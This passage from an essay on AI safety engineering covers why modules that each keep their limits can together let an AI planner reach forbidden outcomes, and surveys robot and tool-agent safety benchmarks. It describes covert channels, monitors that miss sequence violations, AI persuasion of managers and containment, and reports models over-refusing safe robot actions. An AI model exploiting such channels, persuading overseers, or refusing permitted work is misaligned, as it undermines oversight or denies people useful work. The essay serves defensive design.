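| hall A | rule 2 adds robots in hall A | the same |
| hall B | rule 3 adds robots in hall B | the same |
| some other hall | rule 4 adds robots in some other hall | no rule uses it |

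Before the repair, the planner can reach the forbidden capability and keep expanding. If the robots in each hall earn enough to rent the next one, the executive can fill a third hall, then a fourth, for as long as there are halls to rent. The closure doesn't show this growth because it records only whether each capability is present, not how many halls there are. After the repair, the firm can still rent other halls, but layer 2 won't put robots in them.

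Both modules stayed within their limits throughout the first run. Layer 3 never paid more than its cap, and layer 2 never used a hall that the firm didn't hold. But those two limits together did not guarantee the limit the designers cared about. Layer 2's new limit guarantees it for every robot that layer 2 places.

Restricting where robots can be placed covers every way of getting a hall. The designers could instead have broken the chain at rule 1 by forbidding layer 3 to lease halls, but the firm might also buy a hall, borrow one or acquire one along with another business, and each would need its own rule. The list should identify halls by measured position, since the planner might be able to rename a new building "hall B".

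The check on the repaired design can miss a route to the forbidden capability if the list of rules is incomplete. Suppose layer 3 can also pay contractors, and a contractor will install robots in any hall that its customer holds. The designers then need a fifth rule, with authority to hire contractors and some other hall as its prerequisites. If they add that rule and the starting set includes the authority to hire contractors, the closure contains the forbidden capability again. If they omit the rule, the algorithm wrongly reports that the factory is safe.

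### How fast the check is, and what it leaves out

The closure algorithm takes a number of steps proportional to n + mk, where n is the number of capabilities, m is the number of rules and k is the largest number of prerequisites in a rule. For 1,000 capabilities and 10,000 rules with up to five prerequisites each, that is about 51,000 steps. Engineers could run it after every change to the design. Spera's follow-up applies methods from Datalog that update the result when a rule changes, instead of starting again. These methods also record how the system obtained each capability. For robots in another hall, the record would consist of rules 1 and 4, the two places where a designer can intervene.

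The algorithm is fast because capabilities never disappear in this model. Money the executive has spent on rent is still available for wages, so the closure may include things the real factory could not afford. As with the reachable outcomes, including too much is safer than including too little.

The assumption also implies that removing a capability never makes a safe system unsafe. This is true in the model but not in a factory, where a robot without brakes has one capability fewer and is more dangerous. Designers therefore have to leave protective devices out of the set of capabilities and add their failures instead. For example, they could list "can move with its brakes disconnected" as a capability and write a rule specifying what it makes possible.

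Conjunctive dependencies seem to be common in systems that use software tools. Spera used an automatic rule to look for them in 900 recorded tasks from two public benchmarks and found at least one in 383 tasks (42.6%). The rate was 47.4% for ToolBench, in which agents call a wide range of online services, and 36.5% for TaskBench, which includes labels for the dependencies between tools. Two people labelled a tenth of the ToolBench tasks by hand and agreed well with each other (0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement). Spera planned to repeat the count on two more benchmarks but had no results from them.

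The figure shows that designers cannot leave out rules with several prerequisites, but it does not measure how often such rules lead to harm. In Spera's travel-booking example, a harmless conjunctive dependency lets an agent book a flight only once it has both a price and a visa check.

### Errors in the theory

Spera is the paper's only author, works for the company Minerva CQ, and reports a provisional patent on using closure to verify the safety of AI systems. None of this affects the three-capability example, which anyone can check by hand. But several of the paper's other theorems are wrong and could mislead a designer who relied on them.

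One of the paper's theorems states that the number of capabilities an addition to the system unlocks, including itself, is submodular, which means that an addition never contributes more to a larger collection than to a smaller one within it. The paper's own example refutes this. Starting from nothing, adding u₁ or u₂ alone gives one capability, but adding both gives three, because f becomes available only when both are present. A submodular measure would allow at most two. Conjunctive dependencies like this one produce increasing returns, which submodularity rules out.

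Spera uses the theorem to guarantee that a greedy method, which always takes the addition with the largest immediate gain, achieves at least 63% of the best possible total. The guarantee fails along with the theorem. Suppose u₁ and u₂ unlock 100 further capabilities together but none separately, while v and w unlock one each. With two choices, the greedy method takes v and w and ends up with four capabilities, whereas u₁ and u₂ would have given 102. An engineer who ranked modules by what each one adds would likewise examine the most powerful pair last.

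The three-capability example also contradicts the lemma that every capability a system could safely add is the only missing prerequisite of some rule. A system with neither u₁ nor u₂ could safely add u₁, but the example's only rule is missing both. A monitor that watches for rules missing one prerequisite would therefore flag nothing until the planner already had one capability from the dangerous pair.

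Spera's results on computational difficulty also need correcting. The paper defines a minimal unsafe set as an unsafe set that becomes safe if any one of its members is removed. In the factory before the repair, the authorities to lease and to place robots form such a set. Engineers can check whether a given set is minimal by running the closure algorithm once on the full set and once with each member left out, which takes only 11 runs for a set of ten. Spera claims that this problem is coNP-complete, which would mean that no fast method is likely to exist, and the Datalog paper repeats the claim. It could be true only if P = NP, in which case fast methods would exist for a vast range of problems that most computer scientists think have none.

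There may be too many minimal unsafe sets to list. If a forbidden product needs 20 parts and the factory has two ways of getting each one, there are 2²⁰ combinations, or more than a million. A complete list would let engineers check any proposed group of modules by seeing whether it contains one of the sets, but they can still check a group without the list by running the closure on it.

Spera also states that detecting whether any new capability emerges from a combination is P-complete, which would make it hard to speed up by dividing the work among many processors. The proof supports this for a different question, whether one particular capability is reachable. To detect whether any capability emerges, engineers can apply the rules with one prerequisite until they add nothing more, then check whether any rule with several prerequisites has them all met and would add something new. This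 is an easier problem, and the work can be divided among many processors.

### Secrets that escape through a loop

The argument with the sets Lᵢ covers limits that a module keeps or breaks in a single run, such as a speed cap. It doesn't cover secrecy limits, which depend on how different possible runs compare. Suppose the designers want to prevent the executive from signalling to anyone outside, and the factory has a warning lamp visible from the street. If the lamp flashes at noon, nobody can tell from that run alone whether a message has got out. Whether one has depends on whether the lamp would have flashed in the same way if the executive had issued other commands.

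Computer scientists have studied such limits since the 1980s, mainly for military systems that handle secret and public information together. Their basic concept is noninterference. According to SRI's *Computer security theory of noninterference*, one part of a system does not interfere with another if none of its actions can affect the information the other later receives.

*A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (McLean, 1994) explains why the usual theory of composition doesn't cover secrecy. A speed limit applies to each run separately, so it still holds if engineers remove some of a module's possible runs. Secrecy depends on the whole set of possible runs, so making a module more predictable can break a secrecy limit. For example, a lamp that flashes at random reveals nothing about the executive's commands. Suppose engineers replace it with a lamp that flashes only when the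 executive orders more wire. The random lamp could have produced every pattern the new lamp produces, but the new lamp's flashes reveal the orders.

*Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988) showed that two parts can leak no secrets on their own and still leak them when joined. In the example, which McLean describes in detail, each of two machines takes in secret messages and later sends one out for every message received. When a public "cancel" signal arrives, a machine with no message waiting may announce "nothing to cancel" or stay silent. An announcement reveals nothing about earlier messages, since the machine might have finished processing them, and silence reveals nothing either.

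The machines are then connected in a loop, so each one's secret output becomes the other's secret input. A secret message that enters the loop goes round forever and, assuming messages pass between the machines instantly, one of them is always holding it. If both machines announce "nothing to cancel", an observer can be sure no secret message ever entered.

McLean works out how much a hostile program inside the system could reveal by sending secret messages or blocking them. The machines are fast enough that neither leaks anything by itself, and each announces half the time when it has no message waiting. Once they are joined, the observer sees these frequencies:

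| Announcements | Secret messages blocked | Secret message in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Neither machine | 25% | 50% |
| First machine only | 25% | 25% |
| Second machine only | 25% | 25% |
| Both machines | 25% | 0% |

McLean estimates the leak at about 0.17 bits per signal, although the frequencies in the table give 0.16. At either rate, the program could send about one bit every six signals through two machines that individually leak nothing.

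McLean attributes the failure to feedback between the systems. The secrecy property in McCullough's example survives when engineers run two systems side by side, or feed the output of one into the other without sending anything back. In *The composability of non-interference* (1995), Zakinthinos and Lee proved that noninterference survives composition without feedback, as McCullough had conjectured, and gave a method of joining systems that preserves it when there is feedback.

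A factory can't easily do without loops. The executive sends a command to layer 0, layer 1 reports the result, and the executive uses the report to choose its next command. Designers who need secrecy can instead choose a stronger property that still holds when modules are connected in a loop. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) presents one called restrictiveness. McLean proposes a simpler one, separability, which requires every possible behaviour on the secret side to be compatible with every possible behaviour on the public side. It suits only systems in which public events cannot affect secret ones, so it would rule out an executive that changes its secret plans in response to public events.

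Monroe's design has the same problem because the memory-wiped copies of a model exchange messages. Testing one copy for hidden signals would not show whether the whole arrangement carries them.

### Contracts between modules

A module limit survives composition only if its assumptions remain true, so designers need to track those assumptions. They can do this with a contract, which states what a component assumes about its inputs and surroundings and what it guarantees in return. To join two components, designers check that the guarantees of one satisfy the assumptions of the other, without needing to examine how either works inside.

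The mobile robot's stopping distance of 0.7 metres assumes a dry floor, so any module that handles oil needs a guarantee that it won't spill oil where the robot drives. Without that guarantee, the designers have to use the wet-floor distance of 1.2 metres. Some assumptions concern things no module controls, such as how fast people walk, and engineers can support those only with measurements and a safety margin.

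Contracts can also depend on each other in a circle. Suppose two robots share a corridor, and each guarantees that it will stay in its lane as long as the other does. An engineer can't prove both guarantees just by assuming both. The reasoning works if each robot starts in its lane and stays there at the next moment whenever the other has stayed in its lane up to now. Neither robot can then be the first to leave, so neither ever leaves.

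The same reasoning fails for promises that something will eventually happen. If each robot promises to move once the other has moved, both can stand still forever without breaking a promise. Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport worked out general conditions for combining such contracts. McLean notes that their principle applies to properties of single runs, so it does not cover secrecy.

Contracts would not have caught the problem with the leased hall. Layer 2 assumes that the firm holds any hall where it places robots, and layer 3 makes this true by signing a lease. The contracts fit together, and that fit lets the planner reach the forbidden outcome. Spera similarly distinguishes a component that breaks its guarantee from two correct components that together produce something new. Designers therefore need to use contracts to verify that each limit still holds in the assembled system, and a closure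 check or something like it to verify that the limits are sufficient.

### When guarantees come with percentages

Many components have no limit that anyone can prove, and their makers can offer only a success rate. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose contracts for such components in agents that run on language models. Their example is a robot in a care home that a caregiver sends to check on residents in three rooms. Its plan passes through three layers of checks:

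- The user layer checks the plan against the caregiver's request and the home's rules before the robot looks at its surroundings. For instance, it rejects a route through a bathroom with the cameras on.
- The operational layer uses sensors to decide whether the robot may act in the current conditions. It blocks the visit to one room because a clinical procedure is under way there.
- The functional layer controls the robot as it moves. It makes the robot wait when a resident enters the corridor, and limits the force of its arm with a control barrier function.

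Each layer assumes what the previous layer guarantees. Bensalem and colleagues argue that at least three layers are needed, because each check needs information that becomes available at a different time. That is a good reason to check at all three stages. But they count even a single component that makes the checks in sequence as three layers with hidden boundaries, so no design that makes all three checks could be a counterexample. This makes their claim that three layers are required less informative than it sounds.

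For any number of layers, adding their failure rates gives an upper limit on how often at least one fails. If three layers each keep their guarantee in 99% of runs, at least one fails in at most 3% of runs, so all three hold in at least 97%. This is true however the failures are related. If they are independent, all three layers hold in 0.99³ of runs, or slightly more than 97%. If the layers always fail in the same runs, all three hold in 99%.

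Failures that happen together are less harmful here than they were for Monroe's three collision sensors, where only one sensor had to work. The robot needs all three layers to work, so three failures in one run do less harm than three failures spread across three runs.

One of the paper's formulas is wrong when all three layers fail together. It is meant to tighten the 97% lower bound by adding the rate at which each pair of layers fails together. If all three layers fail in the same 1% of runs, each of the three pairs does too, so the formula gives 100%, but the true figure is 99%. The formula gives an upper bound because it doesn't subtract the rate at which all three layers fail together.

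Bensalem and colleagues also give an exact formula, which multiplies three rates: how often the user layer succeeds, how often the operational layer succeeds when the user layer has, and how often the functional layer succeeds when both others have. These rates are hard to measure. Each step an agent takes depends on its earlier steps, so statistical methods that assume independent trials don't apply, and replacing the language model means measuring everything again. The paper describes its formulas as a target for certification because nobody can yet supply reliable numbers for them.

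The chance that a system avoids every failure also falls as it runs. Suppose a module handles each command safely 99.9% of the time, and the executive issues 1,000 commands. If the failures are independent, the chance that the module handles all of them safely is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Without assuming independence, designers can add the failure rates to get an upper bound on the chance of any failure, but here the bound is 1,000 times 0.1%, or 100%, which guarantees nothing. For this method to guarantee a 99% chance of no failures over 1,000 commands, the failure rate must be at most one in 100,000 per command. Testers would need about 300,000 independent trials without a failure to show that with 95% confidence.

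Even that rate would not hold against a planner that had learned which commands make the module fail. A limit that engineers have proved for every command holds no matter which commands the planner sends or how many, provided the proof's assumptions remain true. Designers can reasonably use percentages for accidents such as a failed sensor or worn brakes, as long as the planner can't make those accidents more likely. A planner that controls how hard a robot drives can wear out the robot's brakes, so the module would need to measure their condition itself.

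## Composed systems that have been built and measured

Some machines have failed even though every part did what its specification required. On 3 December 1999, NASA lost contact with the Mars Polar Lander as it began its descent. The lander sent no data on the way down, so the cause is uncertain, but a review board at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory identified a probable one. Each of the lander's three legs had a sensor to detect the ground, and the software shut off the descent engines when a sensor signalled contact. The jolt of the legs unfolding, about 1,500 metres up, could produce a brief false signal, which the software stored. When the software started to act on the sensors at 40 metres, the stored signal would have caused it to shut off the engines. The lander would then have hit the ground at about 22 m/s, roughly nine times its intended landing speed.

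Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) describes the loss of Mars Polar Lander as an accident in which no component failed. Engineers knew that unfolding the legs could produce false touchdown signals and meant the software to ignore them, but the requirements given to the programmers did not mention them. The team ran a test of the whole lander, including the leg unfolding, that could have exposed the problem, but technicians had wired the sensors incorrectly, so no false signal appeared. After correcting the wiring, the team repeated the touchdown part of the test but not the unfolding.

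Leveson also describes an accident at a chemical plant where a computer controlled the cooling water and the flow of catalyst into a reactor. The managers had told the programmers that, if anything went wrong, the computer should leave all its settings unchanged and sound an alarm. One day a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox just after the computer had added catalyst, when it had only begun to increase the cooling water. The program held the water at its low setting, and the reactor overheated and vented its contents into the air. An engineer examining the managers' rule by itself might well have considered it cautious.

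Leveson concludes that safety is a property of a whole system and not of its parts. An inspector can examine a valve to learn how reliably it opens, but whether opening it is safe depends on what is in the pipes and what the rest of the plant is doing. Designers should therefore start with the losses the whole system must avoid, as Doshi and colleagues did when they used her method for their calendar agent. Her argument is compatible with fixed modules, as long as designers consider the forbidden states when they choose the modules' limits.

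In both accidents the fault was in the specification of how the parts would interact. Calculating the reachable outcomes could have caught either fault. For the lander, engineers would have had to include the false signal, which they already knew about, in their model. For the reactor, nobody would have had to foresee that the oil alarm would come at an unlucky moment, because a program that tried the alarm in every state would have found that case.

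### Household robots with short menus

Neither accident involved a planner that chose its own actions. Researchers have tested many such planners in simulated homes, using systems built much like the paperclip factory. In these systems, a language model picks each action from a short list, and a fixed controller carries it out.

*SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024) gave planners 17 actions to choose from and 750 tasks, 450 hazardous and 300 safe for comparison. The researchers tested nine agent designs, all running on GPT-4 without safety instructions. In 300 of the hazardous tasks, the agent received a direct order to do something dangerous. The most cautious design refused 10% of these orders, and most designs refused none. The designs carried out between 16% and 60% of the orders, judging by the final state of the simulated room. The researchers attribute the lower completion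 rates mainly to poor planning. Refusal rates can vary a lot with the model or the set-up. *SafeMind* (2025) repeated the test with GPT-4o, and a design that had refused none of the direct orders refused 37%.

The planner could choose from only a few actions, but they let it break objects and switch on appliances. Before each action, the controller checked whether the action was possible, for instance whether the object was within reach. The controller had no limits designed to prevent harm. The experiment therefore shows that fixing a small set of actions does not make a planner safe, but it does not test modules with well-chosen limits.

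A designer could remove "break" from the menu, but some hazards come from actions that a household robot needs. In one longer task, the robot has to cook a potato on the stove and then water a houseplant, and it must turn off the burner within two steps of turning it on. Lighting a burner is a normal part of cooking, and filling a cup or pouring water on a plant is safe. But if the robot goes straight from the stove to the plant, it leaves a lit burner unattended.

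Every action in that sequence works as intended, so the failure comes from how the actions combine. A check that looked at one action at a time, without tracking the burner, would approve them all, but one that tracked the burner could stop the robot from moving on. The designers could also give the stove module a timer that turns the burner off, which would enforce the rule whatever the planner did next.

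The best design completed 70% of the 50 longer tasks safely and 11% unsafely, and left the rest unfinished. Yin and colleagues also tried a filter between the planner and the controller. GPT-4 inspected each planned step and stopped the run if the step seemed unsafe. The filter blocked some of the directly dangerous actions and many safe ones, but made almost no difference on the longer tasks.

Later tests found similar weaknesses. In *IS-Bench* (2025), agents completed household tasks safely less than 40% of the time. *EMBGuard* (2026), which uses some of the same tasks, tests whether a model can recognise a hazard just before an action. In one example, wiping a sink is dangerous because an electric blender is in it, so the safe plan moves the blender first.

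*SafetyALFRED* (Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gave models seven basic behaviours, such as picking up objects and opening cupboards, and put six kinds of hazard in simulated kitchens. On a sample of 100 examples with written descriptions of the scene, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified 92.5% of the hazards when asked about them, but corrected only 60.1% when it had to do a household task in the same kitchens. With camera images alone, the figures were 52.5% and 33.1%.

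### When better planning brings more danger

A program can check a whole plan exactly if someone has written down the dangers as formal rules. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) does this for 12,279 tasks. In one, a robot has to put down a knife while a child is near the table. Leaving the knife on the table completes the task but puts it within the child's reach, while putting it in a drawer and closing the drawer is safe. The planner is told about the child but not about the rule that makes "place knife on table" dangerous when a child is near. After the planner has written its plan, a program goes through the actions and counts each danger they trigger.

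The researchers tested 23 models on 1,044 of the harder tasks. Gemini 3 Pro failed to produce a workable plan for only 0.4% of them, but its plans were dangerous for about 28%. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting did best, producing workable plans for 99.5% of the tasks, and 81.4% of those plans were safe.

Zhang and colleagues found that the share of tasks a model completes safely is close to the product of two rates:

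safe completion ≈ workable plans × danger avoidance

Across 18 openly available models, a tenfold increase in size raised the share of workable plans by 26.8 percentage points but danger avoidance by only 4.5. Better planning can also increase the number of dangerous plans that work. A model that avoids danger half the time and can plan 20% of its tasks would produce dangerous, workable plans for about 10% of them. If it could plan 99% of the tasks with the same rate of danger avoidance, that share would rise to about 50%.

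No module failed in these tests, and a check on the whole plan would have caught every danger the researchers counted, because they used such a check to count them. The hard part is writing the rules. Ordinary planning software that had the rules could find a safe plan for every task in the final set, because the researchers discarded the tasks where it couldn't. A language model drafted 33,728 tasks with their rules, and automated checks and human reviewers rejected almost two-thirds of them.

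The experiment also gives designers a reason to keep command sets small. When the researchers added 2 to 64 irrelevant actions to the menu in 50 tasks, the share of safe plans fell by an average of 18.6 percentage points across seven models. GPT-5 mini still produced a workable plan for nearly every task, but its share of safe plans fell by 22.9 points. This is evidence about planners that overlook dangers, and a planner that looked for dangerous actions might not be distracted in the same way.

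### Many chances to make a mistake

A planner can be very good at judging individual actions and still produce many unsafe plans. In *CAPSafe* (2026), Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues first asked nine models whether single actions were safe, using 1,000 examples. They then had the models write complete plans for 243 household tasks. Kitchens in the second test had an average of 96 objects and 12 potential hazards. A robot heating a potato, for instance, might find a metal spoon in the microwave or a metal knife on the plate. A program checked for hazards before each action and again at the end for things like a stove left on.

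Gemini 3 Pro identified 99.2% of the unsafe single actions but also rejected 22.7% of the safe ones. With ordinary examples and no safety advice, it achieved the goal in 93.4% of the planning tasks but did so safely in only 35.8%. With examples of safe plans, written guidelines and a chance to revise its plan, it completed 78.2% of the tasks safely.

The researchers take the gap between the two tests as a sign that models struggle to apply what they know over a long plan. But some gap would appear even if a model judged actions equally well in both tests, because each plan has many chances for a mistake. The third column below estimates the share of plans that would be free of hazards if each plan had 12 potential hazards and the model missed each one independently, at its single-action rate. The last column gives the actual share when the model had all the safety advice and a chance to revise.

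| Model | Unsafe single actions identified | Expected plans without hazards | Actual plans without hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2% | 91% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 97.4% | 73% | 70.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.4% | 64% | 72.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.8% | 36% | 50.8% |

The estimate is rough because some plans meet fewer than 12 hazards, and a failed plan may avoid hazards by doing very little. But two of the four models did better than the estimate predicts, so the build-up of small error rates could account for much of the gap once models have safety advice. This is a reason for designers to put limits in the modules. A planner that checks for metal in the microwave 99% of the time will eventually miss some, and a microwave that will not start with metal inside prevents the hazard even then.

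The newest models more often err on the side of caution. In *EmbodiSafety*, Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and other models on 1,632 decisions about robots in generated scenes. A model could tell the robot to proceed, refuse, ask a question or take precautions. If something had already gone wrong, it could also choose to recover or call a person. To pass, it had to choose the right response, identify the risk and suggest a workable next step.

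Claude Opus 5.5 passed 56.1% of the decisions based on one image and 61.5% of those based on a series of images. In the single-image test, it told the robot to proceed in 4.6% of the cases that called for a refusal, a question or precautions. In 49.2% of the cases where the robot could safely proceed, the model chose something else, such as adding unneeded precautions. For GPT-6 Astra, the two error rates were 6.5% and 41.7%.

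These figures can't be compared directly with the refusal rates from 2024, because Cui and colleagues had another language model judge written answers, and no robot carried out a plan through a fixed menu. The results suggest that making a planner more cautious can prevent a lot of useful work. The researchers trained two small models on examples of safe decisions, and in the image-series test neither wrongly told the robot to proceed. But both held back or changed course in 71.9% of the cases where the robot should have proceeded.

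### Checking the calls between a planner and its tools

Safe parts can also form an unsafe whole in software without a robot. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) found that models that were each safe alone could enable misuse when combined.

The strongest results for a check that covers a whole sequence of actions come from agents that use software tools. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, a monitor between a language-model agent and its tools. Engineers write each requirement as a contract in a logic with terms such as "always", "until" and "eventually", so the contracts can cover the order of tool calls as well as their contents.

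Software turns each contract into a finite-state machine, which changes state as the agent makes calls and so records what matters about earlier ones. Before a call goes through, the monitor determines which tool the agent is calling, with what values, and how many times it has already called that tool. If the call would break a contract in a way that no later call could repair, the monitor blocks it and tells the agent why. For example, if a contract requires approval before any refund and limits refunds to $42, the monitor blocks a $50 refund even when the agent has approval. A language model helps to draft the contracts but plays no part in checking the calls.

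Xiao and colleagues tested the monitor on 40 tasks in each of seven customer-service domains, including banking and healthcare. Company policy permitted some of the tasks and forbade others. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the researchers compared four arrangements:

| Arrangement | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 91% | 32% | none |
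| Policy included in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

The monitor prevented nearly all the violations and barely reduced the agent's useful work. Most of the reduction was in healthcare, where the agent could have tried again after a blocked call but did not. With a weaker model, the share of forbidden tasks blocked fell from 94% to 45% when the policy was in the prompt, but stayed at 98% with the monitor, although the weaker agent completed only 68% of the permitted tasks under the monitor.

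The researchers also constructed four runs in which each call was acceptable by itself but the sequence broke a rule. In one, the agent issued a refund before checking the policy, and in another it made more transfers than the rule allowed. ContrAgent caught all four violations, which a guard that looked at each call separately would have missed. A check like this could have stopped the robot with the lit burner. The four constructed examples show that the method works in principle, but not how often it would catch such sequences in practice.

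The results were weaker on recordings of other agents. The researchers ran their contracts on 5,435 unsafe runs by 23 models and caught 75.1% of them. To test whether the monitor had misread the calls, they gave it the correct value of the most important fact in each run, but the figure rose only to 75.4%. They conclude that the remaining quarter broke requirements that no contract specified, so the monitor missed them even though it covered the whole sequence.

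The contracts caught only 54.7% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's 95 recorded violations, which is hard to reconcile with the live test. Had the monitor done no better in the live test, the share of forbidden tasks blocked would have risen from 32% to about 69%, instead of 98%. A designer may therefore not get 98% elsewhere. Two of the three authors also work at Sponsio Labs, which publishes the software ContrAgent grew out of, so independent tests would be useful.

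Checking the whole sequence can reveal violations that don't show in the final result. In another set of recorded customer-service conversations, Claude 3.7 reached the correct final state in all four attempts at between 25% and 60% of the tasks, depending on the domain, but it completed no task four times without breaking a rule. Most of this came from one rule, which forbade writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, Claude completed 59%, 26% and 19% of the tasks in the three domains four times with no violation. A count of violations is therefore a poor measure of danger unless the rules concern harm.

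Some requirements can't be expressed as contracts at this interface. For those conversations, Xiao and colleagues wrote 37 rules that a program could check from the names, values and order of the tool calls, and left out rules that depended on facts in the company's database. The monitor also cannot judge the meaning of free text, so it could check that an agent sent a customer a message after a refund, but not that the message was true. In recorded runs where outsiders had planted hostile instructions in the agents' data, the contracts reduced the attacks' success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded involved no harmful tool call, so the monitor had no call to block.

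ContrAgent's rules have to be correct as well as complete, because it would enforce a mistaken contract just as the Infinity Machine applied its faulty scorers. Before the monitor runs, software checks whether the contracts can all be satisfied at once. This check does not detect a harmful outcome that every rule allows, such as robots filling a newly leased hall in the paperclip factory.

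## Finding effects that bypass the modules

A monitor like ContrAgent can block only the calls that pass through it, but the executive's commands also have effects that no command set lists. Moving an arm makes noise, draws power and leaves a part on a shelf, and a manager may later read about it in a report. These effects occur even if every module stays within its limit and nobody can alter the modules. A designer who leaves one of these effects out of next(s, c) may miss a route to a forbidden outcome.

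### Lampson's confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, described the same difficulty for ordinary programs. A customer wants to run someone else's program on confidential data. The operating system can keep the program away from the customer's other files, but the customer also wants to be sure that the program won't pass the data to its owner. Lampson called this the confinement problem and sorted the possible leaks into three kinds of channel:

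- *Storage channels* are places where the program can write something that others read later, such as a temporary file.
- *Legitimate channels* are outputs that the program has to produce. The owner receives a copy of the customer's bill, for instance, so the amount could encode some of the data.
- *Covert channels* are things that nobody meant to carry information. The program could vary how hard it works the computer, and another program could notice the computer slowing down and speeding up.

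Forbidding a program to call any other program would prevent leaks, but Lampson considered this impractical. He instead proposed masking, in which the customer determines everything the program puts into its legitimate and covert channels. For example, the owner would publish a price list and the customer would calculate the bill, so the program could not affect the amount. For covert channels, the operating system might have to slow the program down or add pointless disk activity. Lampson warned that this could be very inefficient, and suggested that some customers might prefer to only limit the rate of leakage.

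He also doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. A method that Richard Kemmerer published in 1983 at least makes the search systematic. Engineers list everything that the parts of a system share, then note which operations can change each item and who or what can detect the change. Any item that has entries in both columns is a possible channel. For the factory, part of the list might look like this:

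| Shared item | What changes it | Who or what can detect the change |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of a report | the executive | managers |
| Positions of boxes on a rack | layer 0 | layer 1's cameras, staff |
| Time of an order | layer 3 | suppliers |
| Power drawn from the supply | layer 0 | other machines, the electricity company |

The method can't find a channel whose item is missing from the first column. Engineers can look for missing items by running the factory twice with different commands and comparing everything they can measure outside it, but they will find only the differences their instruments pick up.

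Lampson's program has an owner waiting for its signals. The executive may have no one waiting, so a signal matters only if it reaches a person or machine that acts on it. But some side effects can do harm without carrying any message.

### Reports that people act on

The executive has to tell people about stock, breakdowns and spending. If a report persuades a manager to sign a lease, the manager uses an authority that no module limits. To include this in the model, the designer would have to list everything a reader might do after each possible report. If the reports are free text, that could be almost anything the reader can do, so R would probably contain a forbidden outcome.

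AI systems can now change people's minds more effectively than skilled people can, at least in text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell participants whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

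The AI persuaders, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had instructions to persuade by providing information. Most of the human persuaders were competing for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues themselves and had about eight hours of paid preparation. For each group, the table gives the AI systems' lead over it and its effect on agreement compared with the control group.

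| Human persuaders | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a tournament of 1,154 online workers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last lead comes from a comparison within one experiment and the others come from a pooled analysis, so the AI totals differ slightly between rows. The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their improvement was small enough to be due to chance. When the researchers estimated each human persuader's effect separately, none was above the AI average.

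In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21.3 pence compared with the control group. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence.

Much of the AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much they can write. They averaged 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the number of checkable factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Participants were very poor at noticing them, since the share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05)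 with how strongly they felt their partner had lied.

A designer could therefore weaken the executive's influence by capping the length and frequency of its messages, and would lose little besides some speed and detail. But the slowed-down AI still changed opinions by nearly 10 points, about as much as the best human group. The experiment also changed length and speed together, so it doesn't show whether a cap on length alone would be enough.

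Persuasion could be easier or harder in the factory than in the experiment. A manager knows the business and can check some claims, but may read the executive's messages every day for years, and the researchers did not test repeated persuasion on that scale. Five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline helps little when a message leads to a binding decision, because the company is still bound by a five-year lease after the manager stops believing in it.

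Fixed forms restrict the executive much more than a word limit does. If a daily report has five fields with ten possible entries each, the executive can send only 100,000 different reports, so each carries at most about 17 bits of information. A 200-word report drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could carry more than 2,600 bits. The executive can't fit an argument into 17 bits, but it can still lie, and a false "yes" under "safe to enter" could get someone killed.

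Lampson's masking rule suggests filling in such fields without the executive. The gate's own sensor can report whether the arms have power, and layer 1 can send its stock count straight to the managers. Layer 3 can order by product code from a fixed catalogue, so the executive can't write to suppliers in its own words. The executive still affects the entries through its actions in the factory, but it no longer chooses how to describe those actions.

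But managers then lose the executive's explanations, which may be one of the main reasons for having a capable planner. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, consider an AI that can answer only a few multiple-choice questions. They expect this to stop the AI from persuading people to release it, but also to make it far less useful and harder to study. A factory could compromise by letting the executive explain its plans to engineers who have no power to sign contracts or change modules, although those engineers might then persuade the people who do.

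### Records that serve as memory

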